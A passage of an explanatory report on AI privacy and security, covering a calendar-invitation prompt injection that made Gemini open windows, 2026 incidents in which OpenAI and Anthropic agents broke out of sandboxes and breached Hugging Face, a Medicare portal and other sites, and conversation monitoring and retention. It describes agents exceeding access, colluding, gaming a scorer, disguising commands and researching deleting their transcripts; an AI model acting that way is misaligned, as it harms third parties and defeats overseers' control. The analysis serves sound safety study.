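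CaMeL also assumes that the user's request is trustworthy. A user who tells the assistant to follow the instructions in a file gives the file's author control, and no technical boundary can detect the mistake. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) describes how an attacker may also learn secrets indirectly, for example from how long an operation takes, or manipulate what the assistant tells its user. Such manipulation can threaten physical safety even when no data leaks. If someone plants a false allergy or dose in a patient's notes, a doctor may act on the assistant's summary of them.

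### Leaks without an attacker

CaMeL's rules depend on someone deciding in advance who may see what. People make many such decisions as they go, following the norms that contextual integrity describes, and an assistant that writes their emails and minutes has to make similar ones.

Mireshghallah, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Keep a Secret?*, built a set of tests called ConfAIde to see whether models could judge when information should stay private. In the easier tests, models had to judge how sensitive people would find a type of information, such as their health, and whether they would accept a particular use of it. GPT-4's answers correlated with people's at 0.8 on the easiest test, but at only 0.1 at the third level of difficulty, where one character had to decide whether to reveal another's secret.

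The hardest test used 20 invented meeting transcripts. In one, before Kate joins the meeting, her colleagues discuss her serious health problems and agree to keep the matter between themselves. They also mention that only $10,000 of funding remains, which everyone needs to know. The model has to write a summary for everyone, or a task list for Kate, that mentions the funding but not the private discussion. GPT-4 revealed the private information 39% of the time and ChatGPT 57%, although the researchers had told both to protect privacy.

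The researchers checked these summaries by searching for exact words, so they could have missed paraphrased secrets. Both models are now old and were writing text rather than using tools. OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra are closer to current use. They place an agent in simulated workplace software, such as email and project management, with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking files and complicated permissions. Every task has a safe solution, but a careless agent might send a file to the wrong person.

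| Result in OpenAI's workplace tests | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosed data, no confirmation policy | 14.1% | 4.3% |
| Disclosed data, with confirmation policy | 8.8% | 4.5% |
| Any unintended outcome, no confirmation policy | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Any unintended outcome, with confirmation policy | 8.0% | 3.0% |

The confirmation policy specifies when the agent should stop and ask the user, such as before making a purchase or sending certain messages. It cut GPT-5.6 Sol's data disclosure rate by more than a third but did not help Astra, whose rate went from 4.3% to 4.5%. This may be because an agent asks for approval only when it detects that a step is sensitive, and Astra's remaining errors may involve steps it does not detect as sensitive.

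OpenAI deliberately made the tasks difficult, so the figures do not show how often Astra leaks data in everyday work. They also cover only consequences the user did not intend, which is narrower than contextual integrity. If a manager asked an assistant to send head office everything his staff had written about their health, such a test would miss the harm to the staff.

### From a calendar invitation to an open window

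An injected instruction can also cause a device to act. In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) attacked assistants based on Google's Gemini, testing only on their own accounts and homes. Their attacks deleted appointments, extracted emails, revealed a user's location and started a video call that showed the user to the attacker.

In the attacks on a home, the attacker put instructions in the title of a calendar invitation. When the victim asked Gemini about upcoming events, Gemini read the title along with the rest of the calendar. The instructions told it to wait until the victim said something like "thank you". When the victim thanked Gemini, it used the Google Home agent to open the windows. Other invitations switched on the boiler or the lights.

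Google had tried to prevent this by isolating the agents so that only the orchestrator, not the calendar agent, could start the home agent. But the orchestrator read the calendar agent's output, which included the instructions. Peters-Gill and colleagues later found the same weakness in CaMeL, where text from an outsider gained authority when one agent passed it to another.

Nassi and colleagues rated the risk of each attack with a method adapted from a car-security standard, ISO/SAE 21434. They scored how practical an attack was on six factors, from 0 (hard) to 3 (easy), and took the average. The invitation needed an ordinary laptop (3), the skills of a computer science graduate (2), no special timing (3), the victim's email address (2), less than a day's preparation (3) and a common action by the victim (2):

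(3 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 3 + 2) ÷ 6 = 2.5

They classed anything from 2.4 upwards as "very likely". They then rated the financial, operational, safety and privacy impact of each attack, and used the highest of the four. For the open window, the safety impact was "severe", because a burglar could climb in, and the privacy impact was "critical", because someone could photograph the resident at home. The overall risk was critical because of privacy, even though the attack had a physical effect. In the terms used earlier, the window is an enabling failure for the burglary. The safety impact for the boiler was lower, at "moderate".

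Nassi and colleagues rated 73% of the threats they analysed as high to critical. Their label "very likely" describes how easy an attack is, not how many people have suffered one. The victim needed a window or boiler connected to Google Home, and calendar settings that let the attacker's invitation in. The researchers reported their findings to Google in February 2025. Before they published, Google added more requests for confirmation before sensitive actions, stricter handling of links, and software to detect prompt injections. The researchers estimated that such measures could reduce the risks to between very low and medium.

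### Safety and security standards for vehicles

In the method that Nassi and colleagues used, the most serious safety rating is for attacks that could kill. Their example is someone taking control of a moving car. Car engineers have had to deal with this possibility since at least 2015, when researchers remotely took control of a Jeep Cherokee. The engineers use separate standards for faults and attacks.

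ISO 26262, first published in 2011, covers hazards that arise when a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems malfunction. Engineers rate each hazard by how badly it could injure someone, how often the car is in a situation where the hazard could cause harm, and how easily the driver could avoid the injury. The worst combinations require the strictest design and testing. ISO/SAE 21434, published in 2021, covers deliberate attacks. Engineers list what an attacker might want to control or steal, trace how the attacker could get in, and judge how feasible each attack is and how much it could damage safety, privacy, finances and the vehicle's operation.

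For example, a car might brake suddenly on a motorway. Safety engineers following ISO 26262 would ask which sensor or software faults could cause this, while security engineers following ISO/SAE 21434 would ask who could send a false braking command and through which connection. The security engineers need the safety engineers' estimate of how dangerous the braking would be. They also need to tell the safety engineers about security changes, since a check that delays a genuine braking command could cause a crash. The 2018 edition of ISO 26262 requires companies to maintain communication between the two groups.

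This arrangement fits the Physical conception, and it keeps injury and privacy distinct without letting engineers treat security as somebody else's problem.

Safety engineers cannot leave attacks out of their calculations, because an attack can invalidate the assumptions behind them. Suppose a car has two separate checks on braking commands, and each fails to catch one false command in 10,000. If they fail independently, the chance that both miss the same command is:

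1/10,000 × 1/10,000 = 1/100,000,000

An attacker who learns to forge a command that both checks accept can make them fail together every time. The calculation was correct for random faults, but not for this attack. More test driving would not help, because ordinary traffic contains no such commands. Lin and colleagues note that attackers can also target the safety mechanisms themselves.

A carmaker cannot demonstrate that a car is safe without showing either that attackers cannot cause dangerous failures or that something else would prevent injury, even though a vulnerable car may never be attacked. The same applies to a boiler that an AI assistant can control. If known prompt injections succeeded only 0.2% of the time, that would be poor evidence that the boiler is safe, because the next attack may be new. A mechanical cut-out that stops the water from overheating, whatever command the boiler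 receives, would be much better evidence.

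## Breaches carried out by AI agents

In 2026, AI agents broke into other organisations' computers without anyone telling them to, whereas a prompt injection is a person's deliberate attack. The two best-documented cases involved agents that OpenAI was training or testing. Some got into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and another got into an Australian government health portal.

### Hugging Face

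In early July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, some agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, but most of the activity came from an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The company had switched off several safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. It intended each agent to work alone in a sandbox, a closed environment with no direct internet access. But the agents could all fetch software from one shared server inside OpenAI's network. They used this server to leave each other messages, and they exploited a previously unknown flaw to reach the internet through it.

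From 10 July the agents collected login credentials exposed online and used them along with flaws in Hugging Face's systems. They ran code on 41 of the company's production workers, the processes that serve its datasets, and copied four private code repositories. In under 13 hours, they went from running code on a single worker to having administrator-level access across several computing clusters. One agent copied rows from a private dataset into a public one, and another downloaded a 731-megabyte private file from a user's account.

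Hugging Face announced a security incident on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. OpenAI did not link the attack to its own agents until 20 July.

OpenAI then let in three outside investigators. Two were from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, and one was from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents that used the message board and about 700 that joined the attack, out of tens of thousands OpenAI had launched. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. One agent gave the others hundreds of assignments.

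The two reports differ on the motive for the break-in. OpenAI writes that the models were trying to find or steal the solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues infer that they mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. An agent passes an ExploitGym task by submitting a "flag", a piece of data from the system it attacks. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task, so they had little need to steal solutions. But they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way, so they searched Hugging Face for clues about how to fool it. As far as Wijk and colleagues understand, OpenAI had never built that check, and the agents could have submitted their flags and passed.

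Wijk and colleagues' explanation is more convincing because it fits what the agents already had, but the evidence has limits. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. In about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, an agent had disguised some of its commands as other commands. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, although the investigators say the text notes any important removals.

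Many of the agents that cheated had no legitimate way to succeed. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one of the other 700:

(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

Training had encouraged this behaviour. In earlier exercises, some agents had earned a reward after getting round a restriction, and OpenAI found that agents probed restrictions more often as training went on.

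### The Medicare portal

The Australian case began in June, when OpenAI asked an unreleased model to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victoria. The company expected the model to use published statistics it found online. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that the model first tried and failed to get non-public data from another government body. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, which gives researchers aggregate figures from the public health insurance scheme.

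IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reproduces OpenAI's account of what the model did there. It ran commands on the server, retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, and wrote files of its own. OpenAI found no evidence that it had opened anyone's medical records. This was because the portal didn't contain any, not because the agent held back, since it had already worked its way past refusals.

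OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, during a review that followed the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI told the government 29 days later, on 10 September, by emailing an address where members of the public report security flaws. Nobody at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, noticed the email for almost 36 hours. The agency rated the incident "low" in impact and took the portal offline on 15 September. The prime minister's office heard about the breach on 19 September.

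The email had said there was no evidence that the model accessed credentials. But *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI's public apology of 28 September, quoted by IT-Online, lists credentials among the things the model retrieved.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised again to a parliamentary committee in Sydney on 6 October and said the company had delayed because it wanted more facts. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he agreed that the breach might have gone undiscovered without the email. By then, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving misaligned agents and was spending over $500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of data for more. Anthropic's head of safeguards told the committee that his company had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and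 found no similar case on Australian government websites.

The number of affected Australian sites also grew. On 24 September the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said the agents' contact with three other sites appeared "entirely normal", as Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported. Four days later OpenAI disclosed that agents had used an exposed access key to query a Victorian health reporting system, and that a crime statistics tool in New South Wales had returned internal logs to a model. TechRadar's *OpenAI’s AI accessed government files, and its disclosure email was weirdly cheerful* describes a case that emerged later, in which a model researching wildfires sent specially written queries to a fire-history service in New South Wales and inferred details of its database that were not meant to be public.

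### Misconfigured tests and everyday work

In the Hugging Face case, the agents broke out of a sandbox that OpenAI had tried to close. In some other cases, the testers had left a way out. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's account of a test at Irregular, a security company. Irregular had intended the test to be offline, but a setup mistake connected it to the internet. The invented target happened to have the same name as a real website, and the model attacked the real site.

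Anthropic disclosed a similar problem on 30 July. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model broke into three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. A malicious package that Mythos 5 placed in a public software library ran on 15 systems.

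OpenAI's August post that covered Irregular also described an incident during tests by the UK AI Security Institute. The institute has since used a complete simulation, which puts no real organisation at risk, to measure how often models attack targets outside their task. With OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra carried out an unrequested supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software they rely on, in 29.2% of runs. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was 6.3%, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). Astra had leaked data less often than its predecessor in OpenAI's workplace tests, so a model's good behaviour in an office task is weak evidence of how it will behave in a hacking task.

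| Case | Task | Route to outside systems | What the agents reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Hacking test, intended to be offline | Agents broke out through a shared server | Production systems, private code and data |
| Medicare portal | Research question, online by design | Agent exploited a flaw in the portal | Internal files, credentials, aggregate statistics |
| Irregular | Hacking test, intended to be offline | Tester's mistake left the internet connected | A real website with the invented target's name |
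| Anthropic's three cases | Security tests | Misconfigured tests | Three organisations; a package ran on 15 systems |

The Medicare case is the closest of these to everyday work, because nobody had asked the agent to attack anything. However, the model was experimental and lacked the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products. IT Brief describes unauthorised actions by another OpenAI model during a limited internal rollout. Earlier models had tended to stop when they met a restriction, but this one kept looking for ways round it. OpenAI withdrew access, then redeployed the model with restrictions after further training and changes to its monitoring.

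### An intruder without malice

Nobody at OpenAI intended to break into Hugging Face, so the break-in was a safety failure under Lin and colleagues' division by intent. Hugging Face still had to respond as it would to a criminal's attack, for example by replacing stolen credentials.

Hugging Face needed defences against an attacker even though there was no human attacker. Unlike random noise, the agents tried one route after another and told each other what had worked. The argument that accidents and attacks need different defences therefore does not hold in this case.

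Adding a test of the agents' intent would not be a good way to fix the definition. A company with stolen files shouldn't have to settle whether a model's written reasoning amounts to an intention, which is a hard philosophical question, before deciding what has happened. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped to write Hugging Face's own report, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". But Wijk and colleagues found that agents joined the attack despite recognising in their written reasoning that it was outside their task. Agents also did extensive research into editing or deleting their own transcripts. This looks more like knowing rule-breaking than an innocent mistake.

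Confidentiality avoids the difficulty because it depends on permission. The agents had no permission to read Hugging Face's private files, whatever anyone intended.

The people involved will still describe the same event differently. For Hugging Face, it was a security failure. For the user whose private file an agent downloaded, it was a breach of confidentiality, and would also have been a breach of privacy if the file had contained information such as patients' records. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the agents' actions were misaligned with the goals of their tasks, which makes the event an alignment failure. All these descriptions are correct, but they call for different responses. Hugging Face has to fix its flaws, someone has to tell the user, and OpenAI has to change how it trains the model.

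In the Medicare case, some people did not hear about the breach because it was treated as a purely technical problem. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* quotes Kwon as explaining that staff thought of it as a "technical situation" and wanted to contact their technical counterparts. Services Australia made a similar choice. Nine days after the email arrived, a minister's office asked the agency's head of information security whether he had involved Australia's AI Safety Institute. He replied that he had not, because the initial effort had gone into the cyber incident.

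The Accident conception covers these breaches well. Amodei and colleagues included reward hacking in their 2016 list of problems, and OpenAI uses the same term for what its agents did at Hugging Face. Anyone who defines AI safety in terms of accidents therefore has to accept that a breach of confidentiality can be a central example of an AI safety problem.

### Ordinary mistakes

A less dramatic reading is that companies failed to contain risky software, a problem that existing security practice already covers. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) points to gaps in OpenAI's monitoring and governance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warnings or failed to act on them.

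OpenAI's own chronology supports this reading. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, after the shared server had failed, investigators found that an intruder had gained administrator-level control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the server and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again the next day. Many workloads had also shared one set of login credentials, which is a well-known security mistake.

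On this view, a company should treat an agent like an employee it does not trust, giving it few permissions and monitoring every route by which it could send data out. OpenAI partly agrees, writing in its report that isolation, strong authentication and minimal permissions remain as vital as ever.

Better containment would probably have prevented the Hugging Face breach. It would not have helped much with the Medicare portal, because OpenAI wanted that model to be online. A stronger sandbox also does not address why a company's own software keeps attacking it. After the incident, OpenAI repeated ExploitGym tasks with the standing instructions and surrounding software of its commercial products, and found that this could reduce the models' tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. These were OpenAI's own preliminary experiments, but they suggest that changing a model's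 behaviour matters as well as containing it.

The case for seeing these breaches as ordinary security failures is strongest when looking at the victims' systems. The Medicare portal was an old system with a flaw that let an outsider run commands without a password. A human intruder could have used the same flaw, and fixing it was routine security work.

### What the developers changed

OpenAI began shutting down ExploitGym on 20 July, and five days later it stopped all training and use of the research model. It is restricting its research systems' access to the internet and putting high-risk work behind two separate layers of network controls. It has also expanded the automated monitoring of models' written reasoning and aims to cover all work in which a model can use tools. The most serious alerts page staff at any hour. If the teams cannot confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false,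 OpenAI expects them to pause the work.

OpenAI says its expanded monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues did not check the claims in OpenAI's report, and OpenAI expanded the monitoring when it already knew what it needed to detect. A better test will be whether the monitoring detects a kind of incident OpenAI has not seen before.

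OpenAI is also changing its training to discourage unauthorised access and the exploitation of weak scoring systems, and it now plans to evaluate alignment in models it never intends to release. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that OpenAI has promised to notify affected organisations immediately and is reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025. Kwon told the committee that real-time monitoring had recently allowed OpenAI to report another breach to the New South Wales government within 48 hours, compared with 29 days previously.

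METR wants all AI companies to systematically log such incidents and investigate the most serious ones in depth. The Decoder reports that METR would prefer independent researchers to carry out these investigations, or at least review them, and to trace the behaviour to training and deployment conditions. Wijk and colleagues did some of this in their work at OpenAI, but their remit did not include OpenAI's earlier training incidents or the company's own response.

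### The Australian government's response

The Australian government ordered a rapid review and accepted all 18 of its recommendations on 10 November. It published the recommendations but not the findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). One recommendation is to consider making companies report misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents involving agents within a fixed time. Companies are not yet required to do so, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026).

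Such a duty could fill a gap in regulation. Services Australia told its minister in a September briefing that the Medicare breach had no regulatory implications, and there was no evidence that personal information had leaked. A rule based on what the agent did would apply in such a case, whatever its developer intended.

Intent is a harder problem for the criminal law. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reported that ministers said in September a taskforce would examine whether anyone had broken the law and whether the law suited AI. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the federal police opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. Officials are considering an offence of failing to prevent such conduct by an AI system, which would presumably not require proof that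 anyone at the company intended a break-in.

The government also plans to create a regulator that can test models and impose penalties. Companies that report incidents promptly can expect some protection from those penalties, which would give a developer in OpenAI's position a reason to report before it knows all the facts. Information Age expects the government to introduce dedicated AI safety legislation in 2027.

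## Monitoring conversations for misuse

OpenAI found many of its agents' breaches by searching logs of the agents' actions. AI companies also search their customers' conversations to find people who may be planning violence, cyber-attacks or fraud. Privacy conflicts with other safety aims here, because a company has to examine what innocent customers wrote to find the few customers who are dangerous.

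### From a flag to a police report

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company monitors ChatGPT:

1. Automated systems scan conversations for signs that a user is breaking the rules. They include classifiers, reasoning models and software that recognises known illegal files.
2. Trained staff read each flagged conversation, along with the messages around it and the user's earlier behaviour.
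3. If the user has broken a serious rule, OpenAI closes the account and any others the same person holds. The user can appeal.
4. A small number of cases that may involve serious real-world harm go to a deeper investigation. Mental health and behavioural experts help with the difficult ones.
5. OpenAI notifies the police if it finds "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

As a case moves along this list, the recipient changes from software to an employee and then to a police officer, and the possible consequences for the user change too. Al-Sibai reported in Futurism that many people were furious when OpenAI disclosed in 2025 that it might pass conversations to the police.

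### Why most flags are wrong

Suppose a company handles 100 million conversations, each with a different person, and 100 of those people are planning serious violence. Its classifier catches 99% of the dangerous conversations and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the rest:

True alarms: 100 × 0.99 = 99

False alarms: 99,999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 100,000

Share of flags that are right: 99 ÷ 100,099 ≈ 0.001

Although the classifier is very accurate, only about one in a thousand of its flags is correct. Dangerous conversations are so rare that even a tiny error rate on harmless ones produces far more false alarms than true ones. Catching all 100 dangerous conversations instead of 99 would add only one true alarm. Flagging only 0.01% of harmless conversations would help much more, but 99 in every 100 flags would still be wrong.

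Staff would therefore read about 100,000 private conversations to find 99 dangerous ones. At five minutes each, that is more than 8,300 hours, or about four years of full-time work for one person. Some of the users will be novelists, and others will be describing a nightmare or their anger at a former partner. These users lose some privacy as soon as an employee reads what they wrote, even if she quickly closes the case.

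Reviewers make mistakes too. If they reported 95% of the dangerous cases and just 1% of the harmless ones to the police, they would report 94 dangerous people and 1,000 harmless ones.

These figures are invented, and the real ones are mostly secret. OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026 but gave no baseline for judging that number (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). Outsiders would need to know how many conversations staff read and how many referrals proved justified. OpenAI plans to publish a safety report in early 2027, covering the second half of 2026, and another every six months after that. TecnoAndroid expects the report to include data and anonymised examples (*ChatGPT, stretta sui contenuti violenti e tutele per i minori*, 2026).

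Looking at several conversations together can make flags more reliable. In the example, a flag multiplies the odds that a person is dangerous by 990 (0.99 ÷ 0.001), from about one in a million to about one in a thousand. A second, independent flag on the same person would multiply the odds by 990 again, to roughly even. This is a good reason to keep logs. But the real gain would be smaller, because the classifier's mistakes about one person are not independent. A crime novelist, for example, may trigger it with every chapter.

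### The Tumbler Ridge account

In February 2026 an 18-year-old, Jesse Van Rootselaar, killed two relatives at home and six people at a secondary school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had flagged the attacker's ChatGPT account eight months earlier. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained in a letter to the Canadian government that staff reviewed and banned the account in June 2025, but did not tell the police because they did not find "credible and imminent planning". OpenAI discovered a second account after the attacker's name became public.

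The classifier had therefore worked, and the dispute is about the later human decision on whether someone who wrote about violence was likely to commit it. The victims' lawyers claim that an internal safety team recommended a referral and that the company's leaders vetoed it. The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026) reports that Jason Kwon denied one part of this claim, saying that OpenAI's chief global affairs officer was not involved in the original decision. Sam Altman, the chief executive, has apologised to the town for the failure to report the account.

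OpenAI has since loosened its criteria and no longer requires a user to have mentioned a target, a method and a time. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the same account if the company found it today. If looser criteria led reviewers in the earlier example to pass on 99% of dangerous cases instead of 95%, but also 3% of harmless ones instead of 1%, the police would learn of four more dangerous people and 2,000 more harmless ones. Those four could include a school shooter, so the change may still be right, but nobody can judge it without the real numbers.

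British Columbia sued OpenAI in California in September. OpenAI had defended its decision partly on grounds of privacy. The province replies that the company's privacy policy already allowed it to give personal data to the authorities to protect the public, as Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* reports. The policy did not require it to do so. The province also wants the attacker's conversations, which OpenAI has given only to the federal police. The province's attorney general said OpenAI had refused to share them with the province, according to Weichel (2026), *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*.

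Canadian experts disagreed about what the law should require. In *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, Owen and Hayes (2026) urged ministers to include chatbots in planned legislation on online harm. In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, Geist (2026) opposed making companies report more of what users write. He argued that such a duty would presumably extend to emails, text messages and stored documents, since technology companies carry almost everything people write. He would instead require companies to publish their standards for escalating a case and how many disclosures they make to the police each year.

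Publishing a standard would not have stopped the attack if the standard was wrong, and Geist accepts that, in hindsight, a report would have been better. But supporters of mandatory reporting need the same information, because legislators who don't know the error rates can only guess where to set a threshold.

Companies can also choose responses that do less damage when a flag is wrong. OpenAI is making ChatGPT more cautious with users whose recent conversations show signs of possible violence. In serious cases, the software can end the conversation, and repeated cases can lead to a temporary suspension. A wrongly flagged novelist could reasonably complain about losing access for a day, but a police visit would harm her much more.

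### How long companies keep conversations

An AI company cannot compare conversations from different weeks if it has deleted the earlier ones. Many banks, hospitals and law firms had obtained "zero data retention", under which the company stores neither prompts nor answers once it has replied. In 2026 the developers of the strongest models began to restrict this arrangement.

From 9 June, Anthropic required business customers to let it keep their conversations with its most capable models for 30 days. By 9 November, the models listed in Anthropic's *Covered Models* included Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that an attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request until one works, and that an espionage campaign may show up only across many requests. By default, no employee can read the stored conversations.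 A small group of approved reviewers can open them in limited circumstances, such as after an automated flag, and a log that the reviewers cannot alter records each access.

Anthropic expected its data-log requirement to be unpopular and feared losing business to competitors that did not follow, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). OpenAI agreed that some threats can be seen only by looking across multiple conversations. Its head of product policy gave the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software and later asks what security tools can detect.

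OpenAI proposed a different remedy, Private Safety Processing. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes automated systems that compare related conversations while the text stays on the customer's own infrastructure, or on OpenAI's under encryption keys that only the customer holds. If the systems find a problem, OpenAI's staff learn its category and severity but cannot see the text. The customer can investigate and may choose to share more, for example to appeal.

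Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announces a scheme that lets customers store conversation logs in their own cloud accounts. Anthropic's software searches the logs and sends any flags to the customer, whose staff decide what to do. Anthropic planned to introduce the scheme in phases from the autumn and offered some customers zero retention in the meantime.

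Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that customers now need staff to handle the alerts. A bank can do this, and it has a strong reason to act if a thief is using its account. The arrangement offers less protection if the customer is the attacker, since a criminal front company would receive the alerts about its own conduct. OpenAI's version handles this case better because OpenAI learns enough to close the account.

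Neither scheme covers ordinary users. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* reports that OpenAI's version excludes consumer plans, which never had zero retention. Someone who tells ChatGPT about her illness on a consumer plan therefore has less protection from human readers than an employee who asks it to tidy a spreadsheet under a bank's zero-retention plan.

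The table also draws on OpenAI's rules for its API (the interface through which other companies' software uses its models) and on Anthropic's *API and data retention*. The Google rows give the rules Google had published by 2025.

| Service | Usual retention for conversations | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | Up to 30 days in logs for detecting abuse | Approved customers can have zero retention, which OpenAI may withdraw for particular models; it always keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse |
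| Anthropic API, most models | None by default, though some features store data | Up to two years if automated systems flag the conversation |
| Anthropic API, most capable models | 30 days | Up to two years if flagged; temporary zero retention for some customers |
| Google Gemini API, paid (2025) | 55 days for detecting abuse | Longer where the law requires it |
| Google Gemini consumer app (2025) | 18 months unless the user changes the setting; up to 72 hours with saved activity off | Up to three years for conversations that human reviewers have read, stored apart from the user's account |

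Anthropic can also use flagged consumer conversations to train the models its safety staff use, even if the user has opted out of training. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* lists this as a separate ground for training on conversations.

### Conversations as evidence

A court can order a company to keep or hand over the logs it holds. *The New York Times* and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. On 13 May 2025 Ona Wang, a magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT's output logs, including those it would otherwise have deleted at a user's request. The publishers suspected that people who had used ChatGPT to get round paywalls might be deleting the evidence. The order did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise customers or API customers with zero retention.

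The duty to preserve new conversations ended that September, although OpenAI had to keep what it had already set aside. In November, Wang ordered the company to give the publishers a sample of 20 million conversations after removing details that identified users. OpenAI objected that more than 99.99% of them had nothing to do with the case. Sidney Stein, the district judge, upheld the order in January 2026.

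Removing names protects people imperfectly, as the Netflix Prize showed, but the court also restricted who could see the sample, which reduces the risk considerably. Although monitoring for misuse did not cause this dispute, the case shows that a company cannot guarantee to delete its logs after 30 days, because a judge may order it to keep them.

*United States v. Heppner* (2026) concerned whether a user can keep such conversations out of court. Bradley Heppner, a businessman facing fraud charges, had used Claude to prepare documents about his possible defence and then gave them to his lawyers. Federal agents found the documents when they searched his home. His lawyers invoked attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer, and the work-product doctrine, which protects material prepared for a lawsuit.

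Judge Jed Rakoff rejected both claims in February. He reasoned that Claude is not a lawyer and that Heppner could not expect confidentiality, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to collect users' conversations and disclose them to the authorities. Heppner's lawyers also had not told him to use Claude, and Rakoff indicated that the result might have been different if they had.

In the same month, a magistrate judge in Michigan refused to order a plaintiff to hand over material about her use of ChatGPT (*Warner v. Gilbarco*). The two rulings can be reconciled because she was representing herself, so the work was her own preparation for the case, and because sharing information with a software company is not the same as sharing it with the opposing party.

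Shorter retention at Anthropic would not have helped Heppner, since the agents took the documents from him. The reasoning about confidentiality matters beyond his case, because a company that reserves the right to review and disclose conversations may weaken its users' claims that those conversations were private. That objection would not apply to a service whose staff could not read the conversations, but the objection that Claude is not a lawyer would remain.

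### Summaries in place of transcripts

Anthropic developed Clio to study how people use Claude without having staff read individual conversations. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues described it in *Clio* (2024). A model first writes a short summary of each conversation, leaving out names and other private details. Software then groups similar summaries. Another model gives each group a title and a description, and Anthropic discards any group that comes from too few accounts. After a final automated check for private information, analysts see entries such as "help with job applications", with an estimate of how common each one is.

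Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on almost 20,000 invented conversations whose topics they knew, and it recovered the distribution of topics with 94% accuracy. On real traffic, Clio revealed a network of accounts producing spam for search engines, although each conversation looked harmless alone. Clio also helped Anthropic find harmless uses that its classifiers tended to flag, such as planning battles in Dungeons & Dragons. Correcting such errors means that staff have to read fewer harmless conversations.

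Clio cannot replace the pipeline that flagged the Tumbler Ridge account. The rule that hides small groups, which protects a patient with an unusual illness, would also hide a lone attacker with an unusual plan. When Clio does find a suspicious group, someone has to trace it back to particular accounts before the company can close them, and this removes most of the privacy protection.

Clio also lacks the mathematical guarantee that differential privacy provides. It depends on models leaving out private details when told to, and GPT-4 often failed at this in the meeting-summary tests by Mireshghallah and colleagues. Clio's repeated checks and minimum group sizes make leaks less likely, but Anthropic can show only that its tests found few.

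### Confidential computing

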